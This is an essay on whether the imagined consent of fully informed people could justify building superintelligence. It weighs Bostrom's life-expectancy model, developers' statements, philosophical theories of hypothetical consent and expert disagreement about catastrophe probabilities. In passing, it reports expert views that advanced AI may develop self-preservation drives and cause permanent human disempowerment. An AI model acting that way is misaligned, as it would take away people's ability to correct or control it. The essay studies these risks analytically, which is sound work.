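# Who decides what fully informed people would consent to regarding AI risk

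## The argument that informed people would accept the risk

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Doctors appeal to it when a patient is unconscious, and some philosophers have used it to justify governments. It might also be used to defend building very powerful AI. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. Some of their leaders think the result could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined other executives and researchers in signing a one-line public statement about the risk of extinction, as The New Atlantis recounts. The same people expect great benefits, including far better medicine. A defender might therefore argue that the people put at risk would accept it if they understood what they stood to gain.

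The argument that informed people would accept the risk depends on someone's account of what those people would believe, how much danger they would tolerate and what they would care about. The person giving that account may be the one who wants to build the AI.

Risk-bearers are the actual people who would suffer if AI development went wrong. If the danger is extinction, everyone is a risk-bearer, including the staff of the developers (the companies building frontier AI and the people who lead, own or work for them). Whether risk-bearers should have a say is now a political issue. In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon posted warnings about AI that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

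### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

A patient who signs a form before an operation gives actual consent. Tacit consent is consent that other people infer from someone's conduct. For example, a diner who orders a meal has agreed to pay for it, even though nobody discussed payment. Hypothetical consent involves no act by the person, only a claim about what they would have agreed to if asked. A surgeon relies on it when she operates on an unconscious stranger and says the stranger would have agreed.

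The essay *Objection 1* (2024) rejects the view, which it describes as common, that our use of AI systems proves we tacitly consent to what the major companies are doing. It argues that consent normally means informed consent, and much of the public knows little about the downsides of these systems. Some people use them only because they fear falling behind at work. Using a chatbot is also very poor evidence that someone would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for better chatbots, and many of the people who bear that risk have never used one.

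Actual consent has its own problems, since people may refuse or never be asked. The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi driver who finds a bridge starting to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström writes that the driver at least had the courtesy to ask, while Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of his eight billion fellow humans.

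If every person had a veto, any project with wide effects would in practice be impossible, and technological progress would stop. But the word "consent" is misleading without a veto because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued, individuals cannot opt out. Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than the agreement of all eight billion people. This would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who know the subject well, and he thinks the world has neither such elections nor such voters.

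Hypothetical consent looks attractive here because it does not require a vote or signatures from eight billion people, and no single holdout can block the project.

### The premises

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Imposing a grave risk on people requires their consent.
2. Building superintelligence imposes such a risk on everyone, and nobody has asked most of them.
3. If they had full information, they would agree.
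4. So it is permissible to build superintelligence.

The argument needs a further assumption to reach its conclusion. The first two premises alone count against building AI. The claim that informed people would agree reverses that only if hypothetical consent can substitute for actual consent, which many philosophers deny. If it can, the argument depends almost entirely on whether informed people really would agree.

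The claim that informed people would accept the risk is about the informed person, an imagined version of someone who bears the risk, rather than about actual people, most of whom have never studied the odds of an AI catastrophe. It relies on idealization, which means replacing a person's actual beliefs or attitudes with those they would have under better conditions, in this case full information. Three inputs must be specified before anyone can work out what the informed person would answer.

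- Beliefs: how likely catastrophe is, how good success would be, and what happens if nobody builds superintelligence.
- Risk attitude: how much weight the person gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones of the same probability.
- Values: what makes an outcome good or bad in the first place. A person might care only about their own remaining years, or also about their children, or about whether humanity has a future at all.

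Together these give a risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the informed person would still accept the risk. Häggström discusses a closely related number, the "Faust parameter", a term he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who put his own at 2%. Two people can agree on all the facts about AI and still choose differently. If both believe the chance of extinction is 10%, the one with a threshold of 2% will refuse and the one with a threshold of 50% will accept.

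Full information can at best settle what a person believes. It can't settle how cautious to be or whether to care about great-grandchildren. One could assume that informed people would keep the attitudes real people have, but someone would then have to find out what those attitudes are and decide which to keep and which to correct. Whoever does this acts as a proxy for the people who bear the risk, stating on their behalf what they would accept.

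### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has quantified this trade-off in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He leaves out future generations and more exotic matters, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

His simplest model offers two options: launch now, or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.) With it, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is roughly 0.07% a year, and at a constant 0.07% a year a person can expect to live about 1,400 more years. Against this stands a probability x that the launch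 immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

If launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone, for example, people would live an average of 700 years, compared with 40 without launching. At 98%, the average falls to 28 years, which is worse than not launching.

The general version replaces the lifespans with yearly death rates, m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and adds weights for the quality of life, q₀ before and q₁ after. With a constant death rate m, a person lives 1/m years on average. So staying put is worth q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching wins if

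x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the cut-off rises from about 97% to nearly 99%. Changing only the belief about what superintelligence could do for ageing can move it much further. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. With no gain in quality, the formula then puts the cut-off at about 33%.

Bostrom compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, a small daily risk of death keeps adding up, and the patient can expect to live some months. The patient might die during the operation, but if it works, it brings many healthier years. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used. A roulette player who declines to pull the trigger walks away unharmed, but he argues that humanity has no such safe option,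 since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The comparison with surgery is fair to the extent that refusing superintelligence would also lead to deaths. Bostrom writes that the decision to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they discount future years, whether a more skilful surgeon may come along, and how much better they would feel afterwards. A surgeon can ask the patient, but superintelligence would affect everybody at once, and Bostrom himself finds that the best timing differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable would lose less by waiting.

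He starts with the two-option model, then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay on his measure is often months or a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

### From a person's interests to a person's consent

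Bostrom calculates which choice is in living people's interests, measured by how many more years it gives them and how good those years are. He does not report what people would say if asked, and in a footnote he explains why their answers can differ from their interests. People may hold different beliefs about the danger, care about a grandchild or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. He adds that some may want to hurry AI along for glory, profit or influence. He states twice that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

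Some of his wording is bolder than that. In the paper's abstract, he calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting", and he heads one table of cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk". But when a reader objected that the model makes a 97% risk of doom acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, given its assumptions, and that it ignores many important factors, such as how the gains and losses fall on different people.

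The calculation becomes an argument from consent only if someone adds a premise, roughly that a fully informed person agrees to any gamble that raises their quality-adjusted life expectancy. Bostrom does not assert this premise. It is a strong claim because it assumes that an informed person cares only about the length and quality of their own life, and is indifferent between 40 certain years and a 1-in-35 chance of 1,400 years with death today as the alternative. Bostrom thinks most people are more cautious than that, and his later models allow for it. Patients of sound mind sometimes refuse operations that would probably lengthen their lives, and a surgeon is not allowed to treat the expected gain as consent.

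### Who makes the argument

Few developers appear to make the consent argument explicitly. In public, they tend to defend the work on other grounds or concede that nobody gave permission.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an example of the second. When Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025; CBS News), and he called for regulation. He did not suggest that the public would approve if it knew more.

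Altman himself raised the problem in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes the remark and complains that the board never came about and that the companies never asked the public anything. People who want a say might still accept the bargain, so the remark does not show that outsiders would turn it down, only that Altman expected them to object to others deciding for them.

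Altman defends going ahead by pointing to the benefits and the difficulty of stopping. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes his argument that the upside of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) is so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. He came somewhat closer to the language of consent in an exchange described in The New Atlantis. Altman asked whether his interviewer would push a button to stop AI if it meant that we could not educate every child in the world extremely well. The interviewer then asked about a button that would avert a 5% chance of the end of the world, and Altman said he would push one to slow things down. Each was asking the other to consider the stakes and choose. Neither said what billions of absent people would choose, so this evidence does not justify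 attributing to Altman the argument that informed people would accept the risk.

Matthew Barnett, a prominent defender of faster AI development, does not base his case on consent. In June 2025, in the comments on his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for the benefits, though he doubted that they currently do. Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals but is much less coherent for a whole society, and asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. He preferred to weigh costs against benefits, and judged that for people now alive the benefits of faster progress clearly outweigh the risks.

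This avoids the weakest step in the consent argument, since Barnett needs no claim about what anyone would say. But he still has to estimate the dangers and the gains and decide how to weigh them against each other. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that delaying AI by a year would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. A decade's delay to cut the risk by one point would not be, he argues, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom faster medical progress might have saved. He also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the danger. Someone who rejected any of these judgments could get a different result from the same method. Greenblatt had asked what would happen if 100 randomly chosen people studied the trade-off for several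 months with expert help. Barnett guessed that they would favour roughly the current pace, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation. He doubted that he would change his mind even if they called for a pause, though he said this would depend on the details of the exercise.

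## When an imagined consent can stand in for a real one

Even if we were certain that everyone put at risk by superintelligence would consent to it if fully informed, they still would not have actually consented. Whether that matters depends on what consent is for, which philosophers have debated for decades.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts with three cases in which people readily appeal to hypothetical consent. An unconscious woman in an emergency room needs a blood transfusion, which she would accept if she were awake. A citizen has never agreed to the authority of the state, but would have done so if he had been rational. A walker is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who doesn't share his language holds him back by force, which the walker would have agreed to if he had known the bridge was unstable.

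The woman lacks consciousness, the citizen lacks rationality, and the walker lacks information. Defenders of the AI gamble appeal to what people would say if they had more information, so their argument looks most like the bridge case.

### An agreement nobody made

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had tried to justify principles of justice by showing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

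He imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player may say, correctly, that the second would have accepted this rule if they had discussed it before the game. But the second player made no such agreement. The remark is really a way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair, and if it is fair, the imagined agreement adds nothing.

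In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The consent argument for AI is less obviously unfair because it imagines people who know more than they do now, rather than less. But someone is still using an imagined yes to override what a person actually says.

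Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. He would have agreed to it at the time, so he lost nothing when the doctor went ahead without asking.

Enoch explains the force of the objection by describing consent as a power, like the power to make a promise. A power has no effect until somebody uses it, so hypothetical consent seems useless.

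### The transitivity argument

Another objection starts by asking why the unconscious woman would accept the transfusion. Presumably she wants to go on living, fears death and cares about people and projects that she would otherwise lose. These look like good reasons for the doctor to proceed, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch sets the objection out in steps, which for the transfusion go like this:

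1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

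Rejecting the second premise means claiming that she would consent for no reason. That is hard to believe, because we imagine someone awake, rational or well informed so that she would respond better to the relevant reasons. The third premise is also hard to reject. Enoch notes, though, that if she would agree for a bad reason, that reason would cause her consent without justifying anything, and the argument might fail. He mostly sets such cases aside and grants everything up to step 4.

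If the objection succeeds, it seriously weakens the argument about AI. Suppose informed people would accept the gamble because it raises their life expectancy. Then whether the launch is justified depends on the extra years, and the imagined consent adds nothing. The defender would have to weigh harms against benefits, as Barnett does.

Enoch rejects the argument's last step with a comparison from science. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but several different structures might make it soluble, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The best explanation of some biological fact may be simply that the substance is soluble, because any of those structures would have had the same effect. Solubility can therefore be a real explanation even though it depends on physical facts.

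Consent could work in the same way. The woman might agree out of fear, blind obedience to doctors, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in roughly all the cases where she would agree, and only in those, then the doctor needs to know whether she would agree, but not why. People already treat actual consent this way; a surgeon with a signed form doesn't have to approve of the patient's reasons for signing.

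Enoch thinks this reply suits some imagined conditions better than others. The condition "had she been conscious" leaves the woman with her own reasons, good or bad. "Had he been rational" is more doubtful, because asking what a rational citizen would accept may just be a way of asking what there is good reason to accept. He makes an exception for theories on which being rational only means choosing effective means to one's own ends. He tentatively groups "had he been well informed" with "had she been conscious", because we care only that the walker would have changed his plans, not why.

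This suggests a check on anyone who says that informed people would accept the risk from AI. An informed person might refuse because her religion forbids it or because she is cautious by temperament. A defender who cares about consent has to accept that refusal. If the defender replies that a properly informed person wouldn't be so timid, the condition has changed from "informed" to "rational", and the argument again rests entirely on the expected gains.

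### The test for idealizing

The reply from multiple realizability shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To decide whether it can replace actual consent, Enoch proposes a general test for idealization. One asks why the real thing matters, then whether the idealized version serves the same purpose. Hypothetical water fails this test because water matters to a thirsty person for quenching thirst, which hypothetical water can't do.

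Other idealizations may be legitimate. Suppose a philosopher claims that to be red is just to look red, and a critic points out that things sometimes look red when they are not. The philosopher may revise the claim to "looks red to normal observers in good light". The revision is legitimate if the reasons for holding the theory never depended on what actual observers see. Otherwise it is an ad hoc way to escape counterexamples.

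There is a good case for idealizing information in particular. David Sobel makes it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), replying to an earlier paper by Enoch. Their debate about well-being concerned whether something is good for a person because she would want it if she were informed. Sobel argues that information has an obvious purpose, because it lets her see what an option would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it when she tries it. Likewise, a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best might involve cleansing the palate between flavours.

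That is a respectable reason to consult the informed person about what would benefit a risk-bearer, which is the question Bostrom's calculation addresses. But it doesn't justify treating the informed person's answer as the risk-bearer's permission, just as knowing that someone would love pineapple doesn't entitle anyone to put it in her mouth.

### Five patients

To find out why actual consent matters, Enoch compares five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are conscious and refuse. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Two more have the same objections but are unconscious, and would not consent if awake. The fifth is the woman from the emergency room, who would happily agree.

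Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three. But he is sure that giving blood to the Christian Scientist is more troubling than giving it to the patient who fears needles, whether both are awake or both unconscious.

The obvious explanations don't account for this difference. Both unconscious patients would refuse if awake, so what they would say then doesn't separate them. What they would say if they were rational doesn't separate them either, because we can stipulate that a rational person would have neither the phobia nor the faith. How the patients feel afterwards can't be the explanation, because Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion.

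Enoch's own explanation is that the Christian Scientist's objection goes deeper. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The needle-anxious patient wants to avoid the needle, but may also want to be rid of the fear, or at least not to act on it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and to go on being someone who refuses it. Her faith is part of how she thinks of herself, so Enoch describes giving her the transfusion as a kind of assault on her self. The anxious patient loses much less when the doctor overrides his wish to avoid the needle, because he would rather not have that wish.

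Enoch adds the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist to test whether hypothetical consent still matters if deep commitments explain the difference. This man is as committed as any other believer, but if he were awake and facing death, he would give in and ask for the blood. While he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch says he does not know what the doctor should do. But the case seems to him different from both that of a steadfast believer and that of someone with no objection, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical consent both carry some weight.

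### Nonalienation and sovereignty

Enoch concludes that consent protects autonomy, and that autonomy involves two concerns. He calls the first nonalienation, which a person has when her life follows her own deep commitments. The second is sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter.

An example shows the difference between them. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He explains that he understands the risk, that it is his body and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she infringes his autonomy because the decision is his, even though none of his deep commitments involve salt.

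Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because acting as a person would have wanted respects what she cares about. But it cannot serve sovereignty, because if the decision about the salt belongs to Enoch and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Sovereignty is largely not at stake for the unconscious patients, who are not deciding anything, and this explains his judgments about all five.

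| Patient | Would a transfusion threaten nonalienation? | Would it threaten sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | No | No |
| Unconscious, fears needles | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Yes | No |
| Conscious, fears needles, refuses | No | Yes |
| Conscious Christian Scientist, refuses | Yes | Yes |

In some areas of life, sovereignty matters so much that hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent. When someone refuses sex, no claim about what she would have agreed to under other conditions makes sex with her permissible. Enoch thinks politics comes close to this. He calls it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce an opponent in a real political disagreement and then insist that her liberty is intact because the policy fits her deeper commitments. He later wrote in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that a policy may fit a person's commitments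 and still infringe her sovereignty if the state enforces it without her actual consent.

He concedes that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictatorship that ruled according to those commitments, while giving the governed no say, would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

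### People who can answer

Launching superintelligence is much more like the political case than the emergency room case, because most of the people who would bear the risk are conscious and can be asked. Some, including Senator Sanders, have already refused consent by calling for a ban.

Some of these people may be like the patient who fears needles, in that their fear of AI is shallow and they would be glad to lose it once they understood the benefits. On Enoch's account, that would remove only the worry about alienation. They would still be refusing, just as the patient is. Someone would also have to sort the shallow refusals from the deep ones, and a developer is an odd choice to do it. Enoch remarks that we may not want even the state to diagnose which of its citizens' commitments are central to them.

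The bridge case seems to help the defender more, because the walker is conscious and lacks only information. But the bystander may use force because there is no time to explain, and only until an interpreter arrives and the walker can decide for himself. Developers have had years to explain the risks of AI to the public. People may die if AI is delayed, but that is a reason to ask the public soon. The bystander is also keeping one person off a dangerous bridge, while a developer would be taking everyone onto one. Bostrom could answer that staying off the bridge is fatal too.

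Sovereignty is hard to apply to AI. Enoch can decide about the salt for himself, but nobody can have the final say on whether the world builds superintelligence. For a shared decision, sovereignty has to mean something weaker, such as a genuine say in the outcome. The people living under the well-meaning dictatorship do not have even that. Opponents of AI face the same limit, since claiming that informed people would refuse does not replace giving people a say in a permanent ban.

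### Whether a refusal can be void

Some philosophers give hypothetical consent a larger role. The boldest proposal is in David Estlund's *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). Since almost everyone accepts that some consent does not count, such as consent given under duress, Estlund asks why refusals should always count.

In Estlund's main example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe wrongly refuses, and Estlund does not believe that he can escape her authority by being despicable. The refusal is void, so Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. It applies even if nobody asked Joe, because neither answer would have changed his duty.

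A defender of AI development could use this reasoning to argue that old and sick people die because of each year's delay in building superintelligence. On this view, a healthy person who blocks it to avoid a modest risk is behaving like Joe, so the refusal is void. This would go well beyond anything Enoch allows, because it would override people who are awake and objecting.

One weakness is that the theory applies only when refusing would be wrong. Joe would have lost little by helping, while a person who refuses to let a company gamble with her children's lives has a serious reason. Estlund also limits the theory to authority, which he defines as the moral power to require someone to act. Joe acquires a duty to help, but this doesn't permit anyone to do anything to him. When people want to interfere with someone's body or property, a refusal often still binds them even if it is wrong. Suppose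 a friend has lent you a car several times and now asks to borrow yours, which you are not using. It would be wrong to refuse, but if you do, the friend still may not take the car. Exposing people to a risk of death also imposes on them, and far more seriously than taking a car.

Another of Estlund's examples suits the defender better. If a roommate never agrees to let you play the stereo, the refusals eventually stop counting. Someone who vetoed every new technology might be like that roommate. But you are still supposed to ask the roommate, and the worst that can happen is unwanted music.

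Estlund says he does not know what distinguishes refusals that lose their force from those that keep it. In a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, he suggests that people have a weightier interest in not being imposed upon than in not having obligations, but adds that the theory needs more work on this point before anyone should accept it. The legal philosopher William Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that consent theories, including normative consent, have too few of the virtues of everyday consent to justify political obligation.

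Enoch also thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to the transitivity argument, because the imagined person is by definition doing what morality requires. Estlund answers that a requirement to consent can rest on deeper facts and still be part of what explains the authority. He may be right, but what a person ought to accept can differ from what she would accept. His later chapter distinguishes two kinds of hypothetical consent. Attitude-based consent starts from the actual beliefs and desires of a particular person, such as a patient in a coma. Standard-based consent depends on what anyone who met some standard of rationality or morality would accept. He finds the connection to a person's own will much clearer in the first kind.

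Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends a more modest role for hypothetical consent. She compares a gardener who weeds a woman's garden after she agrees to pay $25 with one who weeds it unasked and then demands $25 because she would have agreed. The first may insist on the money, but the second has no right to it, even if he is right about what she would have agreed to. On Stark's view, hypothetical consent can still show that a principle is justified and that people have reason to follow it willingly, but enforcing the principle requires actual consent or some basis other than consent.

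If informed people would agree to the risk from AI, that hypothetical consent might still support a principle that societies may run some risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. But it would not authorize a company to run the risk for them, just as hypothetical consent does not authorize the second gardener to collect his $25.

### What imagined consent can still do

Hypothetical consent might make a wrong less serious. Enoch points out that someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think it worse to punch a person who has not agreed to fight. He suggests that hypothetical consent may also affect how wrong an act is, and he credits the philosopher Arthur Kuflik with a related point, that it can matter morally without being necessary or sufficient for any particular moral status. A developer that launched superintelligence without asking anyone would deny people a say either way,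 but the launch would be worse if informed people would have rejected the gamble than if they would have taken it.

Imagined consent can also serve as evidence. A Christian who asks "What would Jesus do?" may treat Jesus's choice as a good guide to what is right without believing that his choice makes it right. Enoch discusses a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop. A stranger may gently touch the passenger to wake them, on the plausible assumption that they would not mind. Little harm follows if the stranger is wrong, but a mistaken guess about whether people would consent to a risk of extinction would do far more. When people are awake, someone can also get better evidence by giving them the information and asking.

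Hypothetical consent is best used for people who cannot answer, such as adults in a coma or with advanced dementia. They once had settled commitments, and a proxy can try to follow those commitments. Medicine and law have their own rules for doing this. Newborns and people not yet born are harder cases because they have no commitments to follow. Asking what they would accept is unavoidably standard-based in Estlund's sense, and the proxy has to choose the standard.

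## Which beliefs the informed person is given

To say what an informed person would accept, a proxy first has to say what that person believes. The term "fully informed" leaves this ambiguous. On one reading, the informed person knows everything relevant, including how the launch of superintelligence turns out. She refuses if she knows that it will kill everyone, and agrees if she knows that it will cure ageing and harm nobody. Either way, she already knows the outcome, so her answer can't show that people would accept a risk.

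Enoch's bystander knows the one fact that the walker lacks, that the bridge is unstable. But nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe, so the informed person can only be someone who knows the evidence available now, such as the results of safety tests, the arguments on each side and the history of other technologies.

People who know much of the evidence on AI risk still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.9%, and from two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, who says 20%, and Yann LeCun, who says less than 0.01%. They don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, since some people count only extinction and others include a permanent loss of human control, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of about 10,000 to one.

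Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to show how this can happen. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the rest. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one, at 1/6, because you are sure of only one star, or as high as 4/6, because all three unseen sides could have stars too. Two people who have seen the same three sides can therefore give different answers without either making a mistake. Lohn distinguishes the randomness of the roll from ignorance about what is on the sides, and argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

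### Whether more information would bring agreement

A defender could reply that the experts disagree because many of them are not yet fully informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. In this survey, 111 AI experts, most of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that we can always turn off, and people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

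Many of these experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. If so, the informed person would be more worried than the average expert.

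That is possible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could run the other way, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a proxy would have to decide which literature the informed person has mastered. The readings hardly changed anyone's mind, but this was a weak test because each text took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage. Only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it.

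Longer discussions have not produced agreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated for four months with superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records of prediction. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's view. In another study that Lohn discusses, a group of sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%.

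The largest recent attempt is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

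Putting 21.5% into Bostrom's formula would be a mistake, because "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The average also hides a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that even after three rounds the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and they conclude that their method exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them.

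### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks people disagree about the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) mainly because they sincerely hold different assumptions. He finds the popular explanation, that each side believes what suits its interests, too glib. Many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and the sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone.

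One of Nielsen's examples is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus. A sceptic says that companies will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen answers that other people can cheaply remove those safeguards. The sceptic then says that governments will control laboratory equipment and catch the cultists, because institutions have usually coped with new technologies as problems arose. Nielsen doubts that they can adapt fast enough this time. By this point, both sides may know the same facts about viruses and AI, but they disagree about how well institutions will perform in circumstances that have never occurred.

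People also differ in how far they trust simple models and informal arguments. Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they believed different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus came later. A person with all the evidence available in 1910 could reasonably have agreed with either scientist. AI may be harder to predict than the climate, because a superintelligence might do something decisive that nobody less intelligent could foresee.

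Nielsen thinks some of the disagreement comes from ignorance. He has met many sceptics who have never seriously tried to understand the best arguments for concern, and he complains that much of the writing by people who are concerned is overconfident. More information would help with both problems, but people still wouldn't know how much weight to give an argument that nobody can yet test, so the proxy would still have to choose a probability.

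### Choosing a probability

The easiest choice is the proxy's own estimate. For example, Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A developer might defend using its own number on the grounds that it sees its systems before anyone else does. But other people who know the field well give very different numbers, and the choice between them can determine whether the informed person would consent. If she takes LeCun's figure as the chance that a launch kills everyone, then on Bostrom's measure she would accept the launch for an extra day and a half of life expectancy. With Yampolskiy's figure, she would refuse it even for an extra 1,400 years.

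A proxy who assumes the informed person would share his own estimate is projecting, which means attributing his own beliefs, preferences or stakes to someone else. People sometimes misjudge others' views on this subject; Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

Forecasting records so far give little help in choosing a proxy by its views on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions from the same tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level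 by then. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

Averaging expert forecasts avoids relying on one person. It works best when individual errors partly cancel out, and in the tournament the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But a proxy must still choose the experts and the kind of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. An informed person willing to accept a risk of up to 10% would consent if given the median and refuse if given the mean. The question's wording also matters, and *Artificial General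 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract unrepresentative experts, none of whom has a track record of predicting AGI.

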